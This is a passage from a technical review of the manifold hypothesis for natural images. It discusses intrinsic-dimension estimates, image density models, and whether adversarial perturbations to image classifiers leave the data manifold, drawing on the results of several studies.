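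Sparse patterns suggest that image patches are grouped around many flat pieces of patch space instead of a single smooth surface. If any 5 of 100 patterns can combine to make a patch, there are about 75 million combinations, each with its own flat five-dimensional piece. Real patches lie near these pieces rather than on them because the strengths of the other 95 patterns are small but seldom exactly zero.

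In *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images*, Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues (2007) studied still smaller patches of 3 by 3 pixels, each a list of nine grey values. *From Loops to Klein Bottles*, which introduces this work, explains that it is important to discard the nearly uniform patches first because they would swamp the rest. The densest part of what remains lies near a Klein bottle, a closed two-dimensional surface that cannot fit into three-dimensional space without passing through itself. One coordinate on this surface is the direction in which the brightness changes, and the other is the profile of the change, which ranges from a steady ramp to a thin line. Turning a ramp by 180 degrees swaps its light and dark ends, while turning a line the same way leaves it unchanged, and this difference gives the surface its twist. *An Analysis on Natural Image Small Patches* extends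 the findings to patches of 8 by 8 and 9 by 9 pixels.

The Klein bottle constrains the manifold of whole images only weakly. Suppose we cut a greyscale photograph of 222 by 222 pixels into 5,476 separate 3 by 3 patches, and every patch lies exactly on the surface. Each patch still has four free numbers: its two coordinates on the surface, its average brightness and its contrast. The photograph therefore has up to 21,904 free numbers, compared with 49,284 for an arbitrary picture. Neighbouring patches depend on each other, which must reduce this number, but we can't tell by how much from the shape of the patch surface. The result also covers only the densest patches, so a patch far from the Klein bottle may be uncommon but still natural.

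### Estimating the intrinsic dimension from distances

One can try to estimate the intrinsic dimension of whole images without finding the surface. On a sheet, doubling the radius around a point encloses four times as many data points, and in a solid it encloses eight times as many. In k dimensions the number grows as rᵏ, so the distances from an image to its neighbours carry information about k. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used a standard estimator that takes the distances T₁, T₂, …, T_m from an image to its m nearest neighbours, in increasing order, and computes

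k̂ = [ (1/(m − 1)) × Σ ln(T_m / T_j) ]⁻¹,

where the sum runs from j = 1 to m − 1. To get one figure for a whole collection, they average the quantity in brackets over all the images before inverting it.

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of an image lie at distances of 8, 9 and 10. The two logarithms are ln(10/8) = 0.223 and ln(10/9) = 0.105. Their mean is 0.164, so the estimated dimension is 1/0.164, or about 6. If the distances were 9.6, 9.8 and 10, the estimate would be about 33. Nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface.

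Using between 3 and 20 neighbours, Pope and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension to be 7 to 13 for MNIST, 9 to 19 for SVHN house numbers, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images had 150,528 pixel values. If the ImageNet estimate is right, a random direction has, on average, at most 0.03% of its squared length along the manifold. The estimate would also weaken the argument that high dimension forces errors to lie close to natural images, because that argument depends on a far higher intrinsic dimension.

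Pope and colleagues also enlarged generated images from 16 to 256 pixels across and found that a classifier needed about as much training data at either size. Adding pixels without adding detail thus seems to have little effect on accuracy, whereas Shafahi and colleagues found that enlarging images of digits had a large effect on robustness.

These dimension estimates are probably too low, because no collection contains enough images. The formula assumes that images are spread evenly throughout the ball containing the m nearest neighbours. But in k dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes 2ᵏ times as many images, or about a trillion times as many for k = 40. The neighbours are therefore far away, and the ball extends past the edge of the data in many directions. No images lie beyond the edge, so the number of images within distance r grows more slowly than rᵏ, which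 lowers the estimate.

Pope and colleagues used BigGAN, a generative model that makes each image from 128 input numbers, to test whether dimension estimates are too low. When 10 inputs varied and the rest were fixed, the estimates for pictures of basenji dogs were around 10. When all 128 varied, estimates from 10,000 images ranged from 20 to 32, barely different from those with 64 varying. The true dimension may be below 128 if the model makes little use of some inputs. A second test avoided this uncertainty by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images in 2,560 independent directions, which guarantees a dimension of at least 2,560. The estimates rose only to between 136 and 197. An estimate of 43 for ImageNet therefore cannot rule out a true dimension in the hundreds or thousands.

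### Separate surfaces for separate classes

A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, yet a handwritten 8 seems to need more numbers to describe it than a handwritten 1. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, proposed that images lie on a union of separate manifolds with different dimensions. They applied the nearest-neighbour estimator to each class and found that the estimated dimension varied widely between classes in five of six datasets, all except SVHN. In CIFAR-100, networks were somewhat less accurate on classes with a higher estimated dimension (correlations of about −0.25).

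Brown and colleagues tested whether the manifolds are separate by using a limitation of many generative models. A model that passes random numbers through a continuous function can only produce a connected set of images, because continuous functions map connected sets to connected sets. If the classes are disconnected, a separate model for each class should outperform one model for all of them, given the same total computation. They scored the generated images by their statistical difference from real ones, so lower scores are better. The single model scored 19.1 on MNIST, and the separate models scored 13.5. Separate models for randomly chosen groups of digits scored 23.7, so the gain did not come from having more parameters.

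Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. On SVHN, splitting the images into random groups worked at least as well as splitting them by class. On CIFAR-100, the separate models did much worse than the single model, which Brown and colleagues attribute to the small number of images per class. The evidence for separation is also indirect, because one class is easier to model whether or not a gap separates it from the others.

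If the classes lie on separate surfaces, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues does not apply to natural images, because it assumes a single smooth generator. The codimension, which is the number of directions that lead off the manifold, also differs between classes. Brown and colleagues add that the dimension may vary even within one connected surface, which their hypothesis does not cover.

### Reading the dimension from a diffusion model

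Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and a trained one contains information about where natural images lie. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of a photograph x and call the result y. The best possible denoiser returns D(y), the average of all the photographs that could have produced y, weighted by their probabilities. A standard identity relates D(y) to the score, which is the gradient of the log density of noisy images:

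score(y) = (D(y) − y) / σ².

The score therefore points from the noisy image towards its denoised version. If σ is small, the photographs that could have produced y all lie on a small, nearly flat patch of the manifold, and their average is close to the point on the manifold nearest to y. So the score points towards the manifold, almost at right angles to it.

For example, suppose the data lie along a horizontal line in a plane and σ is 0.01. At a height of 0.01 above the line, the vertical part of the score is −0.01/0.01², or −100. If σ and the height are both 0.001, it is −1,000. The horizontal part depends on how quickly the density changes along the line, and it hardly grows as σ shrinks. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) proved in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* that the same thing happens near smooth, curved manifolds of any dimension.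 *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) points out that this unlimited growth makes the score highly irregular and complicates analysis of how well a network can learn it.

To estimate the dimension at an image, Stanczuk and colleagues add slight noise to it many times, compute the score of each noisy copy, and count how many independent directions the scores cover. These n − k directions lead off the manifold, so subtracting their number from n gives the dimension, k. The table compares this method with older ones on MNIST and on two sets of artificial images with a known dimension of 100. Principal component analysis (PCA) counts the directions in which the data vary appreciably, either near each image (local) or across the whole set (probabilistic).

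| Method | Pictures of squares (true value 100) | Pictures of blurred blobs (true value 100) | MNIST (true value unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, m = 5 | 38 | 40 | 14 |
| Nearest neighbours, m = 20 | 34 | 35 | 13 |
| Local PCA | 78 | 18 | 38 |
| Probabilistic PCA | 99 | 985 | 706 |
| Diffusion-model scores | 100 | 98 | 152 |

The nearest-neighbour estimates are less than half the true value on both artificial sets, which confirms the downward bias. The MNIST figure of 152 is for the digit 9, the highest of the ten digits. The digit 1 gave 66, and the average is 119. An autoencoder's reconstructions of MNIST also improved little once it could store about 150 numbers per image. The theorem assumes that the data lie exactly on a manifold, but in tests on spheres the method still worked when the data were only very close to one.

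Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, used the density of the noisy images instead. Noise spreads the probability on the manifold into the n − k directions that lead off it, over a volume proportional to σⁿ⁻ᵏ. The density at a point x on the manifold falls accordingly:

log p_σ(x) ≈ (k − n) ln σ + constant.

Doubling σ halves the density for a line in a plane, and divides it by 2⁷⁸⁰ for the toy handwritten 7, which has a codimension of 780. The rate at which the log density falls therefore gives the codimension, and Kamkari and colleagues showed how to calculate it from one trained diffusion model. Their estimates averaged about 130 for MNIST and 170 for Fashion-MNIST.

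The MNIST figure is close to that of Stanczuk and colleagues, but neither method is dependable yet. Kamkari and colleagues got their figures with a simple fully connected network. Their estimates depended strongly on the network design, and their automatic procedure for choosing σ stopped giving sensible results with the design most image generators use. When they ran the method of Stanczuk and colleagues on their own diffusion models, it often returned nearly the full ambient dimension. On a mixture of 10-, 80- and 200-dimensional data in an 800-dimensional space, its average error was 715, compared with 14 for their own method. The ranking of images was more stable than the estimates themselves, and images with higher estimates tended to have larger compressed files (rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.88).

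Even a perfect estimate of dimension would depend on the noise level σ, because it would not detect variation much smaller than the noise. Kamkari and colleagues give the example of a doughnut's surface, which is two-dimensional up close but looks like a one-dimensional ring from far away. Similarly, a photograph can have many more dimensions at the scale of one brightness step than at the scale of fifty.

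### Densities of individual photographs

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a network on 64 by 64 pixel greyscale ImageNet images (n = 4,096) to compute the log density of an image directly. The score at a single noise level gives only the local slope of the log density, which is not enough to compare images in regions with no data between them. So they also trained the network to match the rate at which the log density changes with the noise level. As the noise increases, the separate regions merge into a single Gaussian with a known density, which together with the rate of change determines the log density at every lower noise level.

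Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 photographs gave almost the same log density for each photograph, so the values depend little on the particular training images. The networks could still share a bias, and Guth and colleagues have no proof that their training method finds the true density.

An estimated 10⁵¹⁸⁰ of the 10⁹⁸⁶⁰ possible images at this size are natural. That is a tiny share, but an average photograph still carries 4.2 bits of information per pixel, out of a possible 8. The density of the most probable test image is about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times that of the least probable. The most probable images show small objects on blank backgrounds, and the least probable are filled with dense texture. Textured photographs still appear in the collection because there are far more of them. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) treats this broad spread of densities as a property that synthetic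 training images should reproduce.

Guth and colleagues also measured the dimension around each image, as the average of

‖x − D(y)‖² / σ²

over noisy copies y of x. If x lies on a flat k-dimensional surface, the denoiser removes all the noise except the part along the surface, which has an average squared length of kσ², so the formula gives k. For σ anywhere between about 0.00003 and 0.1, the results for different photographs cover almost the whole range from 0 to 4,096. Probable photographs have low-dimensional surroundings even at fairly small scales, while improbable ones have nearly full-dimensional surroundings even at fairly large scales.

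The usual attack budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, lies within that range of scales. Most changes of this size to an image of a small object on a white background lead away from natural images. But in a picture full of gravel or leaves, most of them may lead to other images of similar probability density, so the idea of leaving a low-dimensional surface hardly applies. Guth and colleagues conclude that their results "challenge simple interpretations of the manifold hypothesis". The results are less informative at the smallest scales, because whole-number pixel values limit the resolution to a σ of about 0.003. The network also gives every image some density by design, so the measured dimension has to reach 4,096 as the scale shrinks.

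Their model is also hard to reconcile with the idea that classes of natural images are disconnected. Under the model, lowering a photograph's contrast raises its probability density, so one can fade any photograph to plain grey and then fade in another without passing through an image less probable than both. Whether two classes are connected therefore depends on whether faint, almost grey pictures count as natural images.

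It is still unclear from later density models which photographs are improbable. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) extends the method of Guth and colleagues to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) describes a rival model that fits ImageNet pictures slightly better on average. This rival model gives higher densities to sharper images than to blurrier ones. The ranking of Guth and colleagues would suggest the opposite, since blurring removes detail. A model that fits well on average may therefore give unreliable densities for individual photographs.

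### Sensor noise and compression

A camera sensor receives a random number of photons at each pixel, so two photographs of a motionless scene differ slightly in almost every pixel value. If this noise is independent from pixel to pixel, photographs vary in all n directions, so the codimension is zero and there is no lower-dimensional data manifold in the strict sense. JPEG compression adds further errors because it stores each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns with rounded strengths, and the rounding errors affect the whole block.

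Rounding also leads to the opposite answer, because an image file of a given size can hold only a finite number of different pictures, and a finite set of points has dimension zero. Both answers are correct at a fine enough scale, so a claim about the dimension of natural images means little without a stated scale. Low nearest-neighbour estimates do not resolve the objection, because the noise that Pope and colleagues added in 2,560 directions barely affected them.

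Supporters of the off-manifold view can reply that the manifold consists of noise-free pictures and that real photographs lie near it. This raises the question of whether an attack moves a photograph farther than noise already has. Suppose the noise in each pixel value has a standard deviation of one brightness step, or 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 150,528 pixel values, the noise has a typical length of 388/255, or about 1.5. This is about ten times the average length of the perturbations, 0.149, that Shamir and colleagues needed to fool their ImageNet classifier. Adding one of these perturbations at right angles to the noise increases the distance from the noise-free picture by only about 0.5%.

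The change in density is a little more noticeable. The perturbation δ lowers the log density by about ‖δ‖²/2σ² on average. Here ‖δ‖ is 38 brightness steps and σ is one step, so the drop is about 722. Across unaltered photographs of the scene, noise alone gives the log density a standard deviation of √(n/2), or 274. The attacked photograph is therefore 2.6 standard deviations below average, which is unusual but not impossible.

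An attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255 is much easier to tell apart from this noise. It lowers the log density by 32 per value, as in the corner-pixel example, and by 4.8 million in total. Camera noise can therefore make the smallest successful attacks hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, but not one that uses the whole standard budget. Even the small attacks would stand out more in most image collections, because reducing a 12-megapixel photograph to 224 by 224 pixels averages about 240 sensor readings into each pixel, which makes independent noise about 15 times smaller.

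These calculations assume that we know the noise-free picture. We don't know it for an ordinary photograph, so we have to rely on a model of natural images in general.

### Why a high density does not make an image natural

A density model can assign higher densities to images unlike its training data than to new images similar to it, so a low density does not reliably show that an image is unnatural. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then computed the densities of new CIFAR-10 images and of house numbers from SVHN. The new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per pixel value and the house numbers 2.39, where a lower figure means a higher density. Over 3,072 pixel values, this difference corresponds to a density about 10⁹⁹⁰ times higher for the house numbers,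 even though the training data contained no SVHN images.

Two other kinds of generative model made the same error. Glow models trained on clothes rated handwritten digits as more probable than clothes, and those trained on faces or ImageNet rated house numbers as more probable than their own training images. However, a model trained on house numbers does not rate CIFAR-10 images as more probable than house numbers. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the error largely to the averages and variances of the image collections. House-number pictures vary less around a similar average, so they fall in a region of high density. Guth and colleagues later found a similar effect within a single collection, where lowering a photograph's contrast raises its density.

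Even when the model is perfect, a point with high density can be atypical. For example, the joint density of 3,072 independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 is highest when all of them are zero, about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than at a typical sample. Yet samples almost never fall near that point, because there is vastly more volume farther away. They lie in a thin shell around it, at a distance of about 55.4 with a standard deviation of only 0.7. A plain grey image has a similar position among photographs, with a higher density than any of the photographs in the examples that Guth and colleagues show.

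*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore tests whether the log density of some images is close to its usual value, rather than whether it is high. This test can reject images whose density is too high, but it sometimes fails. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 images log densities so close to the usual value that no threshold could reliably reject them and still accept new faces.

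The broad range of densities that Guth and colleagues measured makes a typicality test even harder. In the Gaussian example, nearly all samples have almost the same log density, so even a small departure stands out. The log densities of photographs are much more spread out. A perturbation that lowered the log density by 722, as in the noise example, would reduce the density by a factor of about 10³¹³, but the densities of natural images span a factor of 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰. A test that accepts both a bird against the sky and a field of grass would have to tolerate changes in density far larger than the one caused by the perturbation.

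Density also depends on how the file represents brightness. Converting pixel values to a logarithmic scale stretches dark tones and compresses light ones, which changes the density by a different factor for each image. The conversion can therefore reverse which of two photographs has the higher density, even though neither picture has changed.

### What a check on one photograph would require

To check whether a perturbed photograph of a cat is off-manifold, we first have to know which population of images it is supposed to have left. Field's scenes, ImageNet and all photographs taken with phones are different populations, and only some of them include lorries. The definition of the population also has to cover the camera, resizing and compression, because these often change an image at least as much as the perturbations do.

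A definition of the population of natural images would need a scale below which departures do not count. Without one, the population would either include every possible image, because sensor noise could produce any of them, or consist of isolated points, because pixel values are rounded to whole numbers. The scale should come from the differences between repeated photographs of the same scene. Taking it from the perturbation budget would decide in advance whether perturbed images fall inside the population.

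There also has to be a measure of departure that accounts for a picture's content. A single density threshold would reject a photograph of grass before a slightly altered photograph of a bird, so each picture has to be compared with photographs of similar texture and contrast. A cut-off on this measure would have a known error rate, such as rejecting one in a thousand new, unaltered photographs. Some of the rejected photographs would simply be rare, like the card with a dark speck in its corner, so a rejection would show that a picture is unusual but not that it is impossible.

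The hardest requirement is that the density model be accurate in the directions an attacker uses. Like a classifier, a density model learns from a finite set of photographs, so the densities it assigns to slightly altered photographs may be no better constrained than the classifier's labels. Diffusion models have an advantage because they also train on noisy copies of each photograph. But the noise is random, and the small networks of Szegedy and colleagues handled random noise well while failing on perturbations an attacker chose.

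Experimenters who have the original photograph can measure how much of the perturbation lies along the directions in which similar photographs differ at a stated scale. This is easier than modeling the whole distribution of natural images, because it only requires a model of the distribution near the original.

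## Experiments that confine the perturbation to the manifold

If a classifier fails because an attack has taken the image off the manifold, an attack that stays on the manifold should seldom succeed. This is hard to test with photographs because their manifold is hard to describe. Some researchers therefore draw their images with a program, so that they know the manifold exactly. Others approximate the manifold with a generative model.

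### Letters drawn by a known generator

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, generated a set of images called FONTS. Each image shows a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. The shift and shear take two numbers each, and the scale and rotation take one each, so the images of a given letter in a given typeface form a six-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of 28 by 28 pixel images.

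They trained small networks on these pictures and attacked them by projected gradient ascent, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. For each perturbed image, they searched over the six numbers to find the nearest picture the program could draw of the same letter in the same typeface. This was almost always the original picture, so the distance to the manifold was nearly the full length of the perturbation. They concluded that the attacks leave the manifold in an almost orthogonal direction. They found the same on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold near each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours.

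A random perturbation would also leave the surface almost orthogonally. By the √(k/n) rule, about 9% of its length lies along a six-dimensional surface in 784 dimensions, so its distance from the surface is 99.6% of its length. For the 50-dimensional approximation on EMNIST, the figure is 97%. Distance also changes little when more of the perturbation lies along the surface. A perturbation with a quarter of its length along the FONTS surface, nearly three times the random share, would still end up at a distance of 97% of its length. The experiment therefore confirms that ordinary adversarial examples are off the manifold, but not that the gradient favours off-manifold directions more than chance would.

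Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the loss gradient to be orthogonal to the manifold. A well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero on real images, and if the loss is constant along the manifold, its gradient has no component along it. But a loss can be close to zero without being constant. If its steepest slopes along the manifold and perpendicular to it are both 0.001, the gradient makes an angle of 45 degrees with the manifold. The classifiers also made errors on the manifold, so the loss cannot have been constant along all of it.

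*GeoDetect* (2026) compares perturbed images with clean ones, which is more informative than distance alone. It reports that perturbed images have a larger share of their energy in directions where clean images usually have little. However, like the measurements of Malik and colleagues, this result concerns CLIP's internal space, not pixel space.

### On-manifold errors and test error

To search for errors on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues changed the inputs of the generator instead of the pixels:

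maximise loss(f(g(z + ζ)), y) subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3,

where g is the generator, z is the list of inputs that produces the original image, and ζ is the change to that list. Changes of this kind could turn a 5 into a 6, and then a new answer would be correct. They therefore count an image x̃ as an on-manifold adversarial example only if f(x̃) ≠ y and

p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′,

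where p is the true distribution. On FONTS they enforced this by keeping the letter fixed. For handwriting, clothes and faces, they trained a separate generative model for each class.

Attacks confined to the manifold caused errors, but these were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes also made sense to a person, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with the test error, while that of ordinary attacks hardly changed.

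They conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, or accuracy on new images. We would expect this from a search that can try many versions of the same picture. Suppose that a classifier misreads 2% of a letter's possible versions, and that the search in effect tries 100 unrelated versions. It will find an error for 87% of letters. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, it will find an error for only 10% of letters.

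The result for ordinary attacks is only a minor problem for the view that nearby errors follow from ordinary test error. That view predicts that robustness improves slowly as test error falls. In the formula of Gilmer and colleagues, halving an error rate of 2% moves the nearest error only 13% farther away. A budget of 0.3 per pixel could also hide some improvement, and attacks on fully connected networks succeeded nearly 100% of the time whatever the test error. On the face images, though, the average size of the perturbation needed was also unrelated to test error.

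### Curves whose labels a program can recompute

Keeping the letter fixed leaves out the boundary between classes, where a classifier is most likely to be wrong. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) introduces a task that includes that boundary. Each image in its Squiggles dataset shows a curve, and the classifier has to tell whether the curve crosses itself. A program turns 1,200 random numbers into a curve, takes 100 points along it, and shades each pixel by its distance from the nearest point. The same 100 points determine the label, so the program can recompute the correct answer after any change to the 1,200 numbers.

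Each picture depends only on the two coordinates of each point, so the manifold's dimension k is at most 200, while the pixel space has dimension n = 3,600 for images of 60 by 60 pixels. A standard 34-layer network was trained on about 66 million of these images, without repeats. The table gives its accuracy, along with results at twice the resolution. The pixel attacks limit the L2 length of the perturbation.

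| Test | 60 × 60 pixels | 120 × 120 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 98.75% | 99.59% |
| Most damaging on-manifold attack | 94.8% | 98.62% |
| Pixel attack of length 0.15, ordinary training | 12.86% | – |
| Pixel attack of length 0.15, training with noise | 92.84% | 96.50% |
| Pixel attack of length 0.30, training with noise | – | 88.52% |

An attack of length 0.15 spread over 3,600 values changes each by less than one brightness step. That attack lowered accuracy by 86 percentage points, while the most damaging on-manifold attack lowered it by 4. The smaller number of directions on the manifold does not by itself explain the gap. If the classifier were equally sensitive in every direction, an on-manifold attack would have to be at least √(3600/200), or 4.2, times as long to do the same damage. But Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of on-manifold attack, the largest of which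 changed the curve visibly. Beyond a certain size, the attacks did less damage because they more often changed the true label or made the picture easier to classify.

The figure of 94.8% is probably somewhat too high. It comes from the single attack size that worked best across the whole test set, and an attacker who chose the best size for each image would do at least as well. The search also did not use the true label, so it could pass through a misclassified point and continue across the true boundary, where the classifier's new answer is correct.

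The errors that remained were mostly on difficult pictures. Kindermans and Staats estimated each image's distance from the true boundary in the generator's input space. About 6% of ordinary test images were within 0.01875 of it, compared with 53% of the images that the network misclassified without any attack. On-manifold adversarial errors were also closer to the boundary than typical images. But the pixel attack worked on almost any image, including curves with an obvious crossing.

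The higher resolution adds pixels but no new kinds of curve. Accuracy under the on-manifold attack rose, while the ordinary network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. Shafahi and colleagues saw something similar when they enlarged digits. The off-manifold explanation fits this task very well. However, it took a huge training set to make on-manifold errors this rare. The network's accuracy on new images was 97.95% with about 2 million training images, compared with 89.35% with about 33,000.

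### Whether noise inflates the manifold

Kindermans and Staats also trained a network on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08 in every pixel. This raised accuracy under the pixel attack of length 0.15 from 12.86% to 92.84%. They reasoned that noise inflates the manifold like a balloon, so that the attacked images now lie well inside it. They concluded that leaving the manifold explained 92% of the successful attacks.

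The noise has a typical length of 0.08 × √3600, or 4.8, and seldom differs from this by more than 0.2. The noisy images therefore lie in a thin shell around the clean image, and an attacked image only 0.15 away from it is far inside the shell. The probability that random noise is that short is about 10⁻⁴⁶⁴⁰. The attacked image does belong to the noisy distribution in the sense that the density there is about 10⁷⁸¹ times higher than at a typical noisy image. But the network almost certainly never trained on an image so close to a clean one, so the balloon doesn't explain why it classifies the attacked images correctly.

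A better explanation comes from considering one direction at a time. Along any direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, and it moves about 3% of training images by 0.15 or more towards the side the attacker would choose. By the flat-boundary relation of Ford and colleagues, a boundary only 0.15 away in that direction would cause errors on about 3% of the noisy copies, and training tends to remove those errors.

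On this account, noise training works because it gives the data some variation in every direction, as the off-manifold view requires. But the same calculation would apply to a steep direction along the manifold, so the success of noise training doesn't show where the original weakness lay. The on-manifold attacks are better evidence of that. Kindermans and Staats also split the attacks on the noise-trained network into parts along and away from the original manifold. Most of the attacks' power was still off the manifold, so they were not on-manifold attacks in the original sense, even though the changes were concentrated in meaningful parts of the picture.

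At 120 by 120 pixels, the perturbation has to be twice as long as at the smaller size to change each pixel by the same amount. Accuracy under an attack of that length was 88.52%, compared with 92.84% at the smaller size. Kindermans and Staats expect noise training to need still more data as resolution rises, and note that it has worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Errors inside the distribution of rendered scenes

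Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using computer graphics. They rendered about half a million images of untextured 3D models from 11 categories against a constant background. Ten numbers describe the camera and eleven describe each light. They drew all these numbers at random from known ranges, so any image whose numbers fall within those ranges belongs to the training distribution.

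The search starts from a correctly labelled picture and generates slightly different camera settings. It keeps the settings that most reduce the network's confidence in the right category, generates new variations around them, and repeats this up to 15 times. For one standard network, it found an error for 71% of pictures, with an average change of 1.83% in the camera's position. When it changed the lights instead, it found an error for 42%. For vision transformers, the camera search found an error for about 85% of pictures.

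The standard network labelled only 75% of new pictures from the training distribution correctly, and one of the transformers only 58%. A network that mislabels a quarter of pictures will get at least one of five random pictures wrong 76% of the time. The high success rate is therefore unsurprising, though the small size of the camera movements might still be surprising.

Even those movements are not small in pixel space. A coordinate of the camera's position can vary over 16 units, so if the 1.83% refers to this range, the average movement is 0.29 units. At the average distance of 4.25 units from the object, this is a turn of up to about 4 degrees. Such a turn moves edges across the picture and changes its pixels far more than most adversarial perturbations do. The experiment shows that the networks make errors on similar views of the same object, a real weakness, but it does not show what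 causes errors after imperceptible changes.

Madan and colleagues think that errors like these arise because data in high dimensions lie close to the true boundaries between classes. Their best evidence comes from a simpler task, in which the two classes fill separate boxes in up to 500 dimensions. As on the concentric spheres, networks with over 99% accuracy misclassified points close to correctly labelled ones. In the directions the researchers plotted, all the errors lay next to the edge of the class. They couldn't make the same check for rendered objects, because the true boundary between, say, a chair and a table is hard to define.

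A strong dependence on starting weights is not enough to show that a weakness lies off the manifold. The boxes are solid, so no direction leads off the manifold at a typical point, but robustness still depended heavily on starting weights. One network trained on 100,000 points in 20 dimensions was fairly robust. When it was retrained from the same starting weights on newly drawn data, attacks succeeded 8% of the time on average, compared with 99% when it was retrained on the original data from different starting weights.

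### Attacks through a learned generator

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) came closest to an exact manifold for photographs. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes. They then replaced each photograph with the most similar picture the generator could produce, and used these pictures for both training and testing. Because the generator produced every image in the new set, they all lie exactly on the manifold it defines.

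In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), Xiao, Yang and colleagues ran similar attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with generators that take the class as an input. Their ImageNet figures match those of Lin and colleagues in all but one entry, so they should not count as a separate confirmation. The table combines the two studies. In the rows marked "generator", the training images include on-manifold adversarial examples.

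| Images | Training | Unaltered | Pixel attack | Attack through the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | Generator | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Generator | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
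| StyleGAN versions of ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| StyleGAN versions of ImageNet | Adversarial | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| StyleGAN versions of ImageNet | Generator | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are more powerful than off-manifold ones. In their table, this is true of networks trained in the ordinary way only on CIFAR-10, where the difference is two percentage points. On MNIST the pixel attack was stronger, and on the StyleGAN images both attacks almost always succeeded.

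Each kind of adversarial training protected the network mainly against the kind of attack used in it, so these networks have at least two separate weaknesses. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution. Ordinary attacks on such data concentrate on the directions of least variance, and training against them increases the variance the model assigns to those directions. Attacks through the generator concentrate on the directions of greatest variance, where this training barely changes the model. Xiao and colleagues measured the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their analysis therefore supports the claim that ordinary attacks mostly leave the manifold, although they doubt that this explains all adversarial examples.

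Xiao and colleagues also ran a test with equal pixel budgets on CIFAR-10. Confining the attack to the 500 directions of greatest variance reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 12%, confining it to the 500 directions of least variance reduced it to 22%, and an unrestricted attack reduced it to 5.27%. With equal numbers of directions, then, the network was more sensitive to changes along the directions in which images vary most. But if the manifold has 500 dimensions, 2,572 directions lead away from it, and the test used fewer than a fifth of them. Shamir and colleagues allowed the attacker to use all the off-manifold directions, and found that the on-manifold part contributed almost nothing. For an adversarially trained network, Xiao and colleagues report accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% with 1,000 directions each, but their text assigns the lower figure to the directions of least variance,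 which contradicts their conclusion.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how large a change each attack could make. Fawzi and colleagues define r_in as the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label and ends on the manifold, and r_unc as the length of the shortest one that may end anywhere. Since the second search includes every image in the first,

r_unc ≤ r_in

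for every image and every classifier. Under the same pixel budget, an on-manifold attack can therefore never beat an unrestricted one, unless the unrestricted search fails to find an error that exists. When an attack through a generator does better, the likely reason is a larger change to the picture. Xiao and colleagues limited changes to the generator's inputs rather than to the pixels, and they acknowledge that the change in the picture can be large.

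With a tight pixel budget, the result tends to reverse. According to *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a generator often cannot produce a misclassified image within a small distance of the original. The off-manifold view predicts this, but it happens partly because generators reproduce photographs imperfectly. If the closest image a generator can produce is farther from the photograph than the budget allows, the attack fails regardless of the classifier. The paper's method avoids this problem by adding the difference between two generated images to the original photograph, but the sum need not lie on the generator's manifold.

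The quality of the manifold also matters. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, point out that researchers can only roughly estimate the geometry of real image collections. They quote a theorem by Genovese and colleagues, which implies that the worst-case error in locating a smooth k-dimensional surface from N slightly noisy samples shrinks about as

N^(−2/(2+k)).

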